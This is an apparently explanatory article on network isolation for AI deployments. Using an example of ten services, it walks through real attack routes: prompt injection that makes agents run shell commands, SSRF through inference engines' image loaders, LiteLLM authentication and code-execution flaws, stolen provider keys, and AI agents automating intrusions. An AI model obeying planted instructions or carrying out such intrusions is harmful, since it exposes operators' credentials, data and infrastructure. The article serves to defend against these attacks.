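# Network isolation of the services behind an AI model, in the cloud and on premises

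## What is an AI deployment made of, and what does it mean to put a part of it out of reach?

An AI deployment is the set of programs and machines that turns a trained model into a service people can use. Besides the model, it includes programs that receive users' messages, break tasks into steps, look up documents, keep copies of recent results and record what happened. Network isolation limits which of these programs can open connections to which others, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot directly reach the rest. The practice is much older than language models and uses the ordinary vocabulary of network engineering.

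*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, defines a system built on a large language model (LLM) as a set of software components. Besides the model, these may include a user interface, databases, modules that process input and output, and APIs, through which programs call one another. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides a hospital assistant into a web application, an orchestrator, a model, a platform with patients' records and a set of outside tools, then traces attacks as paths from one component to the next. Quite different kinds of attack passed through a few shared choke points. This result comes from one modelled system, but tracing paths is also a useful way to study network isolation, because network rules work by cutting paths between components.

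### Ten services and twelve connections

Take a company that offers its customers an assistant. Ten services do the work, and a letter will do for each.

| Service | What it does | What it holds | Opens connections to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public proxy (P) | Accepts connections from the internet and passes them on | The private key that proves the site's identity | F |
| Front-end model (F) | Takes users' input and answers them; includes the application process around the model | Conversations in progress, a credential for the orchestrator | O, T |
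| Orchestrator (O) | Breaks a task into steps, calls tools and models, schedules the work | Half-finished tasks, credentials for tools and stores | G, C, V, T |
| AI gateway (G) | Routes requests among several model providers and the company's own models | The keys to each provider, prompts and answers in transit | I, T |
| Inference cluster (I) | Runs the inference engine, the software that loads a model's weights (its learned numbers) and computes its output | The weights, and every prompt during processing | T |
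| Cache (C) | Keeps recent results in memory for quick reuse | Answers, session data, the state of tasks | none |
| Vector store (V) | Finds passages by meaning, by comparing lists of numbers that stand for texts | The company's documents, cut into pieces | none |
| Telemetry collector (T) | Receives logs, measurements and traces from other services and forwards them | Those records in passing, access tokens | S |
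| Trace store (S) | Keeps traces, the step-by-step records of single requests | Prompts, answers, tool calls, errors | none |
| Dashboard (D) | Shows staff what the system is doing | Staff logins, a credential for the trace store | S |

Although the company is invented, real deployments have parts like these. Swiss AI Hub's *Docker Network Isolation* lists the containers (packaged programs, each with its own files and network settings) of a real platform, including a reverse proxy, a chat interface, agent workers, a gateway, an inference engine, a cache, a vector database and a telemetry collector. A single program, Langfuse, does roughly the work of the trace store and the dashboard. Larger operators put some of these parts on separate clusters of machines. On the production platform in *Thomson* (2026), authentication, routing and tool execution run on clusters without graphics processors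 (GPUs), and the models run on separate GPU clusters.

Of the ten, the gateway probably has access to the most information. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway at the payments company PayPal, which served more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models in September 2026. A calling program presents only an internal credential. The gateway obtains the outside vendor's key, attaches it to the request and never returns it to the caller. It sends requests for some models to a cluster inside PayPal's private network and requests for others to outside providers. This keeps keys from spreading through hundreds of applications, but it concentrates access to the keys, and to the contents of requests, in one place. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that with commercial gateways,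 the application's encryption usually ends at the gateway, where the operator can read prompts, tool calls, credentials and responses. An intruder in full control of a company's own gateway could presumably read them as well.

The telemetry collector can hold sensitive credentials, although it looks harmless by comparison. OpenTelemetry's *Collector configuration best practices*, written for a widely used open-source collector, warns that the configuration may contain API tokens and private keys.

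The last column of the table lists twelve connections in total: P to F, F to O, O to G, G to I, O to C, O to V, one each from F, O, G and I to T, T to S, and D to S. Each runs from the component that opens it, and the answer travels back along the same connection. The cache, the vector store and the trace store never need to open a connection. The list omits traffic from customers on the internet to P, from staff to D, and from the gateway to outside providers, as well as domain name system (DNS) lookups and traffic between machines inside the inference cluster.

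Ten services make 90 ordered pairs (10 × 9), and a network without internal limits allows a connection for every pair. The example needs only 12 of these connections, so the other 78 are unnecessary. The front-end model needs two, to O and T, but can open nine. The seven extra ones lead to the gateway with its keys, the inference cluster, the cache, the vector store, the trace store, the dashboard and the proxy.

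Networks often start out this open, without anyone making a mistake. Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods, each with its own address. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, all pods can communicate with all other pods unless someone has intentionally segmented the network. An operator who installs the ten services as ten pods without segmenting the network therefore leaves all 90 connections open.

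Even with the 90 connections cut to 12, an attacker who controls F can still reach most of the other services. The permitted connections lead from F to O and T, from those two to G, C, V and S, and from G to I. The attacker cannot reach P or D this way, because no other service opens connections to them. At each hop, the attacker has to break or misuse another service before going further. Security engineers call this spread from machine to machine "lateral movement", and isolation aims in practice to make it slow, difficult and visible.

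Many operators allow somewhere between 12 and 90 pairs. Swiss AI Hub sorts its containers into five networks, and its backend network holds the agents, the gateway, the inference engine, the telemetry collector and Langfuse, all able to reach one another. Those five alone make 20 ordered pairs, of which the example would need six. The same network also holds an environment for executing code. Coarse zones like these are easier to maintain, since whoever adds a service only has to decide which zones it belongs in, but they don't protect services in the same zone from one another.

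### Addresses, ports, routes and firewalls

An IP address is a number that identifies a machine's connection to a network, and a port is a number that identifies one program on that machine. The Linux manual page *ip(7)* defines a socket address as the combination of an interface address and a 16-bit port number, which allows 65,536 values. If the cache in the example has the address 10.0.3.8 and listens on port 6379, any program that uses the cache has to send its packets to that address and port.

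The address 10.0.3.8 is a private one. Rekhter, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *Address Allocation for Private Internets*, set out the three blocks that any organisation may use without asking anyone:

- 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255, about 16.8 million addresses
- 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255, about one million
- 192.168.0.0 to 192.168.255.255, which is 65,536

Thousands of organisations use the same private addresses, so a private address means nothing outside its own network, and routers between organisations should not forward packets that carry one. "Address Allocation for Private Internets" (RFC 1918) set these addresses aside to save scarce public addresses and keep the internet's routing tables small. Its security section is a single sentence stating that the memo does not address security. Private addressing does have a considerable security effect, but that effect is a by-product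 and is limited accordingly.

A subnet is a block of neighbouring addresses that an operator manages as a unit. The notation 10.0.3.0/24 stands for the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits with 10.0.3.0. A route is an entry in a table that tells a machine or router where to send packets for a given block, and packets with no matching entry are not delivered. Putting services in different subnets does not by itself isolate them. A front-end model in 10.0.1.0/24 can still reach a cache in 10.0.3.0/24 if a route joins the two blocks and no rule restricts its use.

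Scarfone and Hoffman's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* defines firewalls as devices or programs that control traffic between networks or hosts with "differing security postures". A simple firewall rule names a source, a destination, a port and a direction. Ingress is a connection opened into a service, and egress is one opened out of it. Under default deny, the firewall blocks all traffic that no rule explicitly permits. A segment is a part of the network with firewall rules controlling the traffic in and out.

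Kubernetes' *Network Policies* shows how these pieces fit together in one widely used system. Without a policy, a pod may open and accept any connection. Once a policy selects the pod for one direction, only listed connections are allowed in that direction, and replies to them are allowed automatically. If policies cover both ends of a connection, the egress rules at the source and the ingress rules at the destination must both permit it. So to let O reach C but keep F from reaching it, an operator can restrict which connections F may open, which connections C may accept, or both. With both restrictions, one can still block F if the other is misconfigured.

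Whoever configures a service also chooses which of the machine's network interfaces it listens on. A machine usually has one or more interfaces that connect to real networks, and a loopback interface that leads only back to the machine. If the service listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, only programs on the same machine can connect to it. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on every interface the machine has.

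The OpenTelemetry collector listened on all interfaces by default until June 2024, when the default became localhost, the usual name for the loopback address. OpenTelemetry's *Hardening the Collector Episode 1* describes the old default as convenient for tests and development but an unnecessary risk in production. The project had discussed the change since September 2022, and a security audit and a published vulnerability prompted it.

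Most of the ten services cannot use loopback alone, however. If T runs on its own machine and listens only on loopback, F, O, G and I cannot deliver anything to it. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends listening on one specific address, such as the pod's own, when loopback will not work. This limits the interfaces on which the service answers, but any machine with a path to that address can still connect.

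### No public address, and still within reach

One service can open a connection to another only if there is a route to the other's address and a route back for the replies. Every firewall along the way, including any on the two machines, must also allow the connection. Finally, a program must be listening on the destination port, on the interface where the packets arrive.

Suppose an attacker at home tries to connect to the cache at 10.0.3.8. The attempt fails at the first condition because no route on the public internet leads to that address. On the attacker's own network, the same address may belong to another device, such as a printer. The cache is internal-only, which means that machines outside the private network have no address or route they can use to open a connection to it.

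Suppose instead that the attacker has taken over the front-end model, at 10.0.1.20, and tries again from there. The connection opens because the private network has a route between the two subnets, no firewall rule covers that pair, and the cache listens on all interfaces. The cache is still as internal-only as it was in the first attempt, and the only change is where the attacker connects from.

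Rekhter and colleagues described this behaviour as a feature in 1996. Private hosts have no direct connectivity to anything outside the enterprise, but they "can communicate with all other hosts inside the enterprise". Offices of that time built networks for this purpose, but it is the main weakness of relying on private addresses in a deployment where one of those hosts takes instructions from unknown users.

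Internet exposure is a property of a single service, while internal reachability is a property of an ordered pair of services. The example has ten services and therefore 90 ordered pairs. An operator can set internet exposure correctly for all ten services, with only P open to the internet, and still leave 78 surplus connections between them.

Published counts of AI systems on the internet measure only how many are exposed. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a count by the scanning company Censys, which found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, up from roughly 164,000 in October 2025. The count does not establish how many an attacker could exploit. An outside scan also cannot find a vector store that has no public address but accepts connections from every container in its cluster, so the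 figures don't show how many deployments are open in that way.

A single setting can cause either problem, depending on where the machine is in the network. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware, listens on 127.0.0.1 after installation and requires no login (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). Its documented setup for several users switches the address to 0.0.0.0, according to *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), which describes a decoy system that imitates AI services to record attacks. On a machine with a public address and no firewall, this change opens the models to the whole internet. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 such servers on 10 November 2026, with signs of access by strangers on 4,209 of them. On a machine with only a private address, the same change opens the models to every neighbouring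 machine with a route to it, and Rapid7's scan would not detect this.

Inference clusters show most clearly what a machine can gain access to by sharing a private network with others. When the inference engine vLLM spreads one model over several machines, they must constantly exchange data. vLLM's *Security* states that all of this traffic is insecure by default and that operators must place the machines on an isolated network. OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes one consequence in *Data exposure via ZeroMQ on multi-node vLLM deployment* (2026). The primary machine opened a socket on all interfaces, and unless a firewall blocked the port, any client with network access to that machine could connect and receive the data meant for the others. A front-end model on the same private network is such a client.

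OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026) covers a worse flaw, in an older version of the engine that is now off by default. Its severity rating classifies the attack as coming from an adjacent network. The maintainers decided against a fix and advised anyone still running that setup to keep it on a secure network. "Secure" here has to mean closed to neighbouring machines, since a private address alone would leave the attack possible.

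Private addresses still shut out everyone without a foothold inside the network, which includes the great majority of those who scan the internet for open services. But the threat considered here begins with an attacker who already controls or manipulates F, which is inside the network.

### Text, requests and code

How much the network can restrict that attacker depends on the kind of control the attacker has, which we can divide into three degrees of access.

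With text access, the attacker can only supply text for the model to read. A job applicant might hide a sentence in an uploaded CV that tells the assistant to rate the candidate highly. Moia and colleagues note that a chatbot's user fully controls what the model receives, so every member of the public has text access to a public assistant. Network rules can't block the hidden sentence, because it travels from P to F over the same address and port as an honest question, and Kubernetes network policies filter by address and port. Filters that inspect the content are a different kind of defence.

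Request access means that the attacker can make the model's tools or its server send network requests of the attacker's choosing. Suppose the orchestrator has a tool that fetches web pages, and a user asks for a summary of a page at the internal dashboard's address. If the tool fetches the page, O opens a connection to D and the contents come back in the answer. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF), which means tricking a server into sending a request to an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. The example allows no connection from O to D, so default deny blocks the request however the user words the prompt. Network rules do not stop an unwanted request from O to the vector store, because O needs that connection for its ordinary work.

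Whether text access also gives someone request access depends largely on the deployment. In the scheme of Moia and colleagues, a plain chatbot has at most a database behind it, while an agent may also have tools and access to the internet. If the model has a tool that fetches addresses, everyone who can send it text gains some request access, unless the tool itself checks each destination.

With code access, the attacker can run programs in a service's process or container. One of the real flaws that Hammouchi and Lenzini imitate is a gateway's connection test that could start a program named by the caller. Similarly, a customer might upload a malformed file that exploits a flaw in F's document reader and starts the customer's own program. That program can try every address and port in the private network, use whatever protocol the receiving service expects, and use any credential it finds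 on F. Network rules matter most at this degree of access. The program can reach nine services on the open network, but only two with the twelve connections.

Even then, the rules have two limits. First, they check the connection and not its contents, so they let through anything F sends to O or T, including attacks. Second, an attacker who gains administrator rights on F can remove the rules enforced there. Ordinary rights are not enough, because Linux lets only privileged processes change a machine's firewall settings, as *ip(7)* notes. A rule enforced by the destination, or by a device between the two machines, stays in force even when the attacker fully controls F.

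The degrees also combine with attacks on the model itself. Nagaraja and Bahsi distinguish conventional attacks on the platform, technical attacks on the model's learned behaviour, and conversational attacks through its prompts, and they observe that one often prepares the way for another. For instance, some attacks on a model require its exact parameters, and an attacker may first have to break into the infrastructure to learn them. In the example, the parameters sit in the inference cluster, which F has no reason to contact directly. A rule that blocks F from reaching I therefore also makes those attacks harder to prepare, although no network rule can inspect a prompt.

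## How do attackers get from the front-end model to the services behind it?

An attacker who can only send text to the front-end model (F) has to make that text trigger a network connection before reaching anything else. The four main ways are to plant instructions that make an agent misuse its tools, trick a server into fetching an internal address, exploit a software flaw to run a program on one of the services, and collect credentials on the first machine to log in to the next. Real intrusions often combine several of these.

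Much of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers leave open to record who attacks them and what the attackers try. Honeypots hold nothing real and nobody defends them, so researchers can't use them to measure how often the same attempts succeed against working deployments. Most of the detailed accounts come from companies that sell security products, which have a commercial reason to stress the danger. The technical details are still useful, but the wording may overstate the threat.

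### Instructions that make an agent use its tools

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read. The text can be the attacker's own message, an uploaded file, a web page or a document already in the vector store. The front end passes what it receives to the orchestrator, which adds it to the rest of the prompt. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text and cannot reliably distinguish the company's instructions from an attacker's. If it follows planted instructions to call a tool, the orchestrator makes that call from its own address and with its own credentials.

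In the example deployment, this route uses only connections that the operator meant to allow, so the attack breaks no firewall rule. It goes from P to F, from F to O, and then over whichever connection the tool needs, such as O to V for a document search. What the attacker gains depends mostly on the tools. If O can only search documents, an attacker whose injection succeeds can read whatever O's credential for V allows, possibly including other customers' files. If O has a tool that runs shell commands, the attacker can run code on O and then try the gateway (G), the cache (C), V and the telemetry collector (T).

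Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, describes attackers looking for command tools of this kind. Wiz, a cloud security company, ran honeypots for LiteLLM (a popular open-source gateway), LangChain, Flowise, Ollama and other AI software. On several agent frameworks, the attackers tried to make an agent run a command to look up a domain they controlled. They could not see the command's output, but when the lookup reached their server, they knew that the command had run and on which target. They then had the machine fetch more commands from a public text-sharing site. The successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency-mining program.

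Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. It captured the commands but not the wording that triggered them, and it reconstructed the prompt it prints from published techniques. Its conclusion that the attackers used injection, rather than some other flaw in the same products, is therefore partly inferred. Wiz also gives no totals for attempts or successes. Still, somebody was searching for agents that would run commands, and the separate identifier for each target suggests that the search covered many machines.

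Attackers can also skip the model and call its tools directly. The LiteLLM gateway can connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), a Wiz study of LiteLLM's code, explains a flaw in how the gateway checked callers on that path (CVE-2026-59822). The gateway accepted both its own keys and tokens meant for outside services such as GitHub. When a token failed the check, the code treated it as belonging to an outside service and let the caller in with an empty identity, so any string of characters would work.

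Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of internet-facing gateways and saw attackers use it against its honeypots. LiteLLM has since fixed it. An intruder with the empty identity could use any tool server that the operator had opened to all keys. LiteLLM's documentation recommended that setting for uses it considered low-risk, such as internal knowledge bases. In the example, the internal knowledge base is V.

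### Server-side request forgery

Some assistants let the user link to a picture instead of uploading it. In the inference engine vLLM, the inference server itself then fetches whatever the link points to.

OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025) describes the resulting flaw, CVE-2025-6242. vLLM's MediaConnector component fetched images, audio or video from addresses in users' requests without adequately limiting which hosts it would contact. vLLM tried to restrict links to files on the server's disk to a directory the operator chose, but this had no effect on network links. The flaw affected releases from 0.5.0 until the fix in 0.11.0.

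In the example deployment, where the cache has the address 10.0.3.8 and listens on port 6379, an attack could go as follows:

1. A customer asks F to describe a picture and supplies a link to port 6379 at 10.0.3.8.
2. F, O and G pass the link along unchanged until it reaches the inference cluster (I).
3. I opens a connection to the cache and asks for the picture.
4. The cache's reply is not a picture, so I returns an error. A closed port would produce a different error, or a different delay.

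The customer now knows that a program is listening at that address, despite having no route to it. By changing the address and port, the customer can map the private network one request at a time. A request may also trigger an action, since some internal services act on any request that reaches them.

The link travels over four permitted connections: P to F, F to O, O to G and G to I. The final step needs a connection from I to C, which default deny blocks because it is not among the twelve permitted connections. The attacker can then target only T, the other machines inside the inference cluster, and programs on the inference server. The same rule stops I from fetching honest customers' pictures from the internet. An operator who wants to accept links therefore has to let I open some outbound connections, or have a separate, tightly confined service fetch the pictures and pass on the files.

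OSV gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10, partly because the attacker needs an account with low privileges. On a public assistant, any customer would have one. The advisory highlights the risk to llm-d, which spreads vLLM over many pods. An attacker could make one pod send false reports about memory use to an internal management service, which might then add or remove machines for no reason, or shut the system down.

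The advisory also argues against leaving the defence to the orchestration layer, because that layer cannot easily distinguish the engine's own requests from those caused by a user. This is a fair objection to filters that try to judge a request's purpose, but it has less force against a rule that blocks all connections from I to C, whatever their purpose. vLLM's remedy is an option to list the domains from which the server may fetch media, so an operator who upgrades without setting it may gain little.

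Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a very similar flaw in LMDeploy, another inference engine. Sysdig, a security company, set up a vulnerable copy as a honeypot. On 22 April 2026 an attacker began using its image loader and sent ten requests in eight minutes. The first tried to get the server's cloud credentials from the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine that can supply them. Later requests tried the usual ports of Redis, a common cache, and MySQL, a common database. Another pointed to an outside domain that would record whether the server could reach the internet. The attacker also called an administrative function that can disconnect the engine's machines from one another and that needed no login by default.

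Sysdig slightly overstates this by calling it a scan of the internal network behind the model server, because none of the six addresses the visitor gave the image loader belonged to another machine on a private network. Four were on the server's own loopback interface, one was the metadata service and one was the outside domain. Firewalls between machines would not have stopped the four loopback probes, because loopback traffic doesn't pass through them. Running the cache and the database on separate machines would have made those probes useless, because only the inference server's own programs would then be listening on its loopback address.

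The best-known figure from this case is the 12 hours and 31 minutes between disclosure and attack. Sysdig counted from the advisory's appearance on GitHub's main advisory page on 21 April, but the advisory had been on LMDeploy's own project page since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig leaves out the earlier date because such pages are hard to search, although an attacker watching the project would have seen the advisory. The figure also comes from one session and one source address, and the decoy could not have caught anyone earlier because Sysdig set it up only after the advisory went live. Even so, both delays are far shorter than a monthly patching cycle. No public exploit code existed at the time, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check.

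How much an attacker can learn from a forged request depends on the response they get back. An image loader is built to read pictures, and a cloud credential is text, so an attacker who uses the loader to fetch a credential may get only an error message. Amazon's newer metadata service is harder to exploit because it requires a session token that a simple fetch cannot request. Sysdig recommends making this version compulsory on inference machines.

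One LiteLLM feature lets an attacker avoid both difficulties. An administrator can create a route on the gateway that forwards requests to any address, and Shriki found that the gateway did not check the address. The gateway returns the complete reply to the caller. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) explains that the caller can also pass along the extra headers that the newer metadata service requires. In tests, Wiz obtained the gateway machine's cloud credentials this way. The attack requires administrator rights, and LiteLLM has not changed the feature because it regards administrators as trusted. In September 2026, The Hacker News knew of no use of this technique against a real deployment.

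### Flaws that let an attacker run code

In the best-documented cases, the vulnerable program was designed to run commands for trusted users but did not check who sent them. LiteLLM lets an operator test a connection to a tool server before saving the connection, and for some tool servers the test starts a program. LiteLLM took the program's name from the request without checking it (CVE-2026-42271). This required a login, but a flaw in the web framework Starlette (CVE-2026-48710) let attackers bypass the login in some configurations. Brandefense, another security company, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the LiteLLM flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026.

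Wiz's honeypots recorded attackers using the connection test to install a cryptocurrency miner. Their program then answered as a genuine tool server would, so the test appeared to succeed. The answer included the output of their commands as the description of a fake tool, so the output travelled back in an ordinary reply on the connection the attackers had opened. Blocking outbound connections would have kept the gateway from downloading the miner but would not have stopped this reply.

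In the example, an intruder with code access on F could send such a request straight to G if all 90 connections were open. If only the twelve are open, F can't connect to G, so the intruder must first take over O or get it to send the request. Network rules offer little help after that, because LiteLLM serves administrative functions and ordinary model requests through the same program and port. A rule that lets O send prompts to G also lets it send the attack. From G, the intruder can continue to I and T.

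Microsoft (2026) reconstructed what intruders did inside a real LiteLLM gateway. It has high confidence that they entered through the gateway's exposed interface, and it finds the evidence consistent with the two flaws described above. The intruders first searched the gateway process's environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) for anything that looked like a key or password. They tried several methods in turn to send these out, in case one failed. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining, removed other attackers' miners from its schedule, and added their own login key to a service account.

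The settings included the address and password of the gateway's database. The intruders used them to log in and copy its tables of model settings and of keys issued to users. The example has no separate database for G, but many real gateways do, which adds a thirteenth connection, from G to the database. The intruders used this connection much as the gateway does, with the right source, port and password, so a firewall rule that lets the gateway reach its database would let them reach it too.

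Network rules could not have stopped one step in the attack Microsoft describes on Kestra, a workflow orchestrator with roughly the role of O. The attackers probably used a flaw that let them skip the login (CVE-2026-49869), then defined a workflow that ran shell commands. Kestra's container had access to the Docker socket, a file that programs use to control the containers on the same machine. The attackers used the socket to read the other containers' environment variables, where operators often keep passwords. If O had access to such a socket and shared a machine with the dashboard (D), an intruder on O could read D's credential for the trace store even though no connection leads from O to D.

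These incidents are better evidence than honeypots because the victims were real deployments. But Microsoft chose the three cases and does not report how many others it examined, and its advice includes using its own Defender products. In all three, the attackers probably came in through an interface exposed to the internet. The cases therefore show what intruders do after reaching a gateway or an orchestrator, but very little about how they might get there from the front-end model.

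A flaw's severity can depend on who can reach the service and with which key. LiteLLM allows administrators to submit Python code that filters prompts, and Shriki found that this code could run with full rights inside the gateway's container (CVE-2026-59821). Wiz presents this as a serious route into the cloud account. The Hacker News reports that LiteLLM's own advisory rates it 2.1 out of 10, because only a highly privileged account can use it. Both views are defensible. An intruder on O cannot use the flaw if G has a strong administrator key and O holds only an ordinary one, but anyone who can connect to G has administrator access if G accepts the example administrator key from the setup guide.

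LiteLLM has needed many fixes in a short time. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reported on two more flaws in October, CVE-2026-35029 and CVE-2026-59823. Operators have to expect that the gateway will have a known, unpatched flaw on some days.

Attackers can sometimes run code on a victim's systems without connecting to them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) describes how an attacker published a poisoned release of LiteLLM in October 2026. The project had accidentally exposed an internal key in May and removed the file that contained it, but never revoked the key. The poisoned version stayed on Python's public package index for about two hours, and Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000. The number of affected organisations is probably much smaller, because automated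 build systems download the same package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. A gateway with no public address was just as vulnerable if its operator installed that release, because the harmful program arrived as an update and no rule on inbound connections would have stopped it.

### Credentials on the first machine

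A service has to hold the credentials it uses to log in to other services, and an intruder who can run code on it can usually read them. On F, the intruder finds the credential for O and can use it to send O tasks that appear to come from customers, over the permitted connection from F to O. On O, the intruder finds credentials for the tools, the cache and the vector store, and uses them over the connections from O to C and from O to V. None of the steps after the first machine requires a software flaw.

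Keys for outside model providers are worse to lose, because they work from anywhere. An attacker who copies one from G can use it from their own computer at the company's expense. Those requests don't pass through the company's network, so its firewalls can't block them. Attackers do this often enough that security companies have named it LLMjacking.

Keeping keys out of files gives limited protection against an attacker who is already running code. Wiz saw attackers on its LiteLLM decoys read the master key from the running program's memory, which required some knowledge of LiteLLM's internals. In another of Microsoft's three cases, intruders modified the document-search platform RAGFlow to send them a copy of every provider key that staff entered from then on. Entering new keys after the break-in would have sent those to the intruders too. Microsoft had seen the server fetch an address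 supplied by an outsider several days before the intruders ran code there, which suggests that they tested for SSRF first. Microsoft has low confidence about which flaw they used to run code.

AI agents can go through these steps very quickly. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a decoy that Amazon set up to look like a tool server, with a fake tool that returned cloud credentials. Within ten seconds, the visiting agent had tested the credentials and opened a second connection over SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, including listing storage and user accounts. Because Amazon made the credentials easy to find, the timing is better evidence of how fast an agent can use stolen credentials than of how fast it can find them.

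Amazon has also seen such agents look specifically for gateways. CJ Moses of Amazon describes decoys that posed as model services from 3 October to 5 November 2026. Attackers running ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated penetration testing, used the decoys as their agents' language model. The agents therefore sent Amazon their instructions, tool histories and notes on earlier targets. According to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026), these records covered hundreds of targets. In one campaign, agents searched for exposed gateways and AI applications, extracted the provider keys, tested them and pooled those that worked. The attackers then used the stolen keys to pay for the models that ran the search.

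The agents graded a lead as level 1, a key that made a working call as level 2, and a find with a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend, as level 3. Their methods were mostly ordinary: default passwords, unfinished installations, management pages without a login, known flaws, and SSRF to reach metadata services. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that the evidence comes from decoys rather than victims' investigations, so little is known about the damage. An agent's own report of success is also weaker evidence than a victim's logs.

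The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) states that some intrusions into real organisations went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. These attacks targeted many industries, not AI deployments specifically. A later FBI notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), lists the use of newly discovered credentials as a common sign of an AI-run attack.

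Many intruders don't go that far. In a case published by the security company Darktrace in July 2026, an attacker took over a server running the LiteLLM gateway, which was connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. The attacker used it to mine cryptocurrency, although an outside specialist quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) called such a gateway "a control point for AI operations". Darktrace saw suspicious use of cloud credentials the next day but, as SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* notes, could not confirm that the two were connected. Mining also appears in two of Microsoft's three cases and in much of Wiz's data. For now, a common outcome of a break-in seems to be a large computing bill, though the attacker could have done much more from the same machine.

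### What counts of exposed servers measure

Published counts of exposed AI servers differ widely, even for the same program. Cisco researchers found 1,139 exposed Ollama servers in September 2025. A scan in April 2026 found over 25,000, a study by SentinelOne and Censys found 175,000, and Rapid7 counted 7,675 in November 2026. Growth can't explain these differences, since the November figure is smaller than two of the earlier ones.

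Differences in method explain more of the variation. Cisco's researchers used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, so they counted only servers in its index. SentinelOne and Censys counted the addresses they saw over 293 days. Their total includes servers that were online only briefly, and it may count a server twice if its address changed. Scans also differ in which ports they try and in what they accept as proof that a machine is running Ollama. A total collected over most of a year will nearly always exceed the number online on any given day, so these four figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

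Decoys also distort counts of exposed LiteLLM gateways. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 gateways through Shodan, and 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. The Hacker News reports that 191 of the 294 had no key set and would have accepted any key. The operators of the other 103 had presumably copied the example. A second scan in August found over 85,000 apparent gateways, but Wiz believes that most were honeypots or test systems. The two totals are not comparable, so there is no current estimate of the share with a default key.

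Counts of attacks have a similar weakness, because one attacker with a fast scanner can make a great many attempts. 林 (2026) reports in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* that attempts against AI software on Amazon's decoys rose from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The median time before such an attempt reached a new decoy fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. These figures are still good evidence that an exposed server will attract attack attempts on its first day.

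Such counts don't include the services that a compromised front end can reach inside a company. An outside scan would not find G even if G accepted the default key, but an intruder on O could test that key with a single request.

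## Why do orchestration and inference services depend on the network for protection?

An intruder on the orchestrator (O) needs a key to use the AI gateway (G), even if it is only the example key from the setup guide. Many orchestration and inference programs, however, require no key and carry out commands from any machine that can connect to them. Their developers left the checks out on purpose, partly for speed and partly because they expected operators to keep untrusted machines away. Such a program has no protection when it is installed on an open internal network.

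Ray is an open-source framework that runs Python programs across many machines. The inference engine vLLM relies on PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running models, and can also use Ray to make several machines work as one server. In the example deployment, Ray could therefore run in O, in the inference cluster (I), or in both.

### A scheduler that runs whatever it receives

A Ray cluster has a head node, the machine that coordinates the work, and worker nodes that do most of it. Developers can use the cluster through three services. The dashboard shows what the cluster is doing, Ray Jobs accepts whole programs to run, and Ray Client lets a developer work interactively on a remote cluster. Each service gives complete access to the cluster and its machines. Ray's *Security* therefore states, "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster." It adds that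 Ray does not distinguish between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence.

Code can also arrive inside ordinary messages. Ray's components send one another Python objects, which they convert to bytes with a tool based on pickle, Python's standard format for this. Rebuilding an object from pickle data can run code contained in the data, so a component may run a sender's code just by reading the message.

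Anyone who can submit a job to a Ray cluster can run code on every node. A job is an ordinary program that runs with the rights of the Ray process on its node. It can get a list of the working nodes from Ray and schedule a task on each by name. Legitimate jobs use the same functions to spread their work. Ray has no access controls between developers and does not isolate jobs from one another, so its documentation tells operators to set up separate clusters for workloads that must not affect each other.

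Suppose O is a Ray cluster of 20 machines, and an intruder on the front-end model (F) can reach port 8265, where the dashboard and Ray Jobs listen by default. With no login required, the intruder can use a single request to start a program that spreads to all 20 machines. The intruder then has all of O's credentials and connections. Bishop Fox, one of the security companies that reported the missing login in 2023, warned that an attacker could access the operating system on every node and try to obtain the machines' Amazon credentials.

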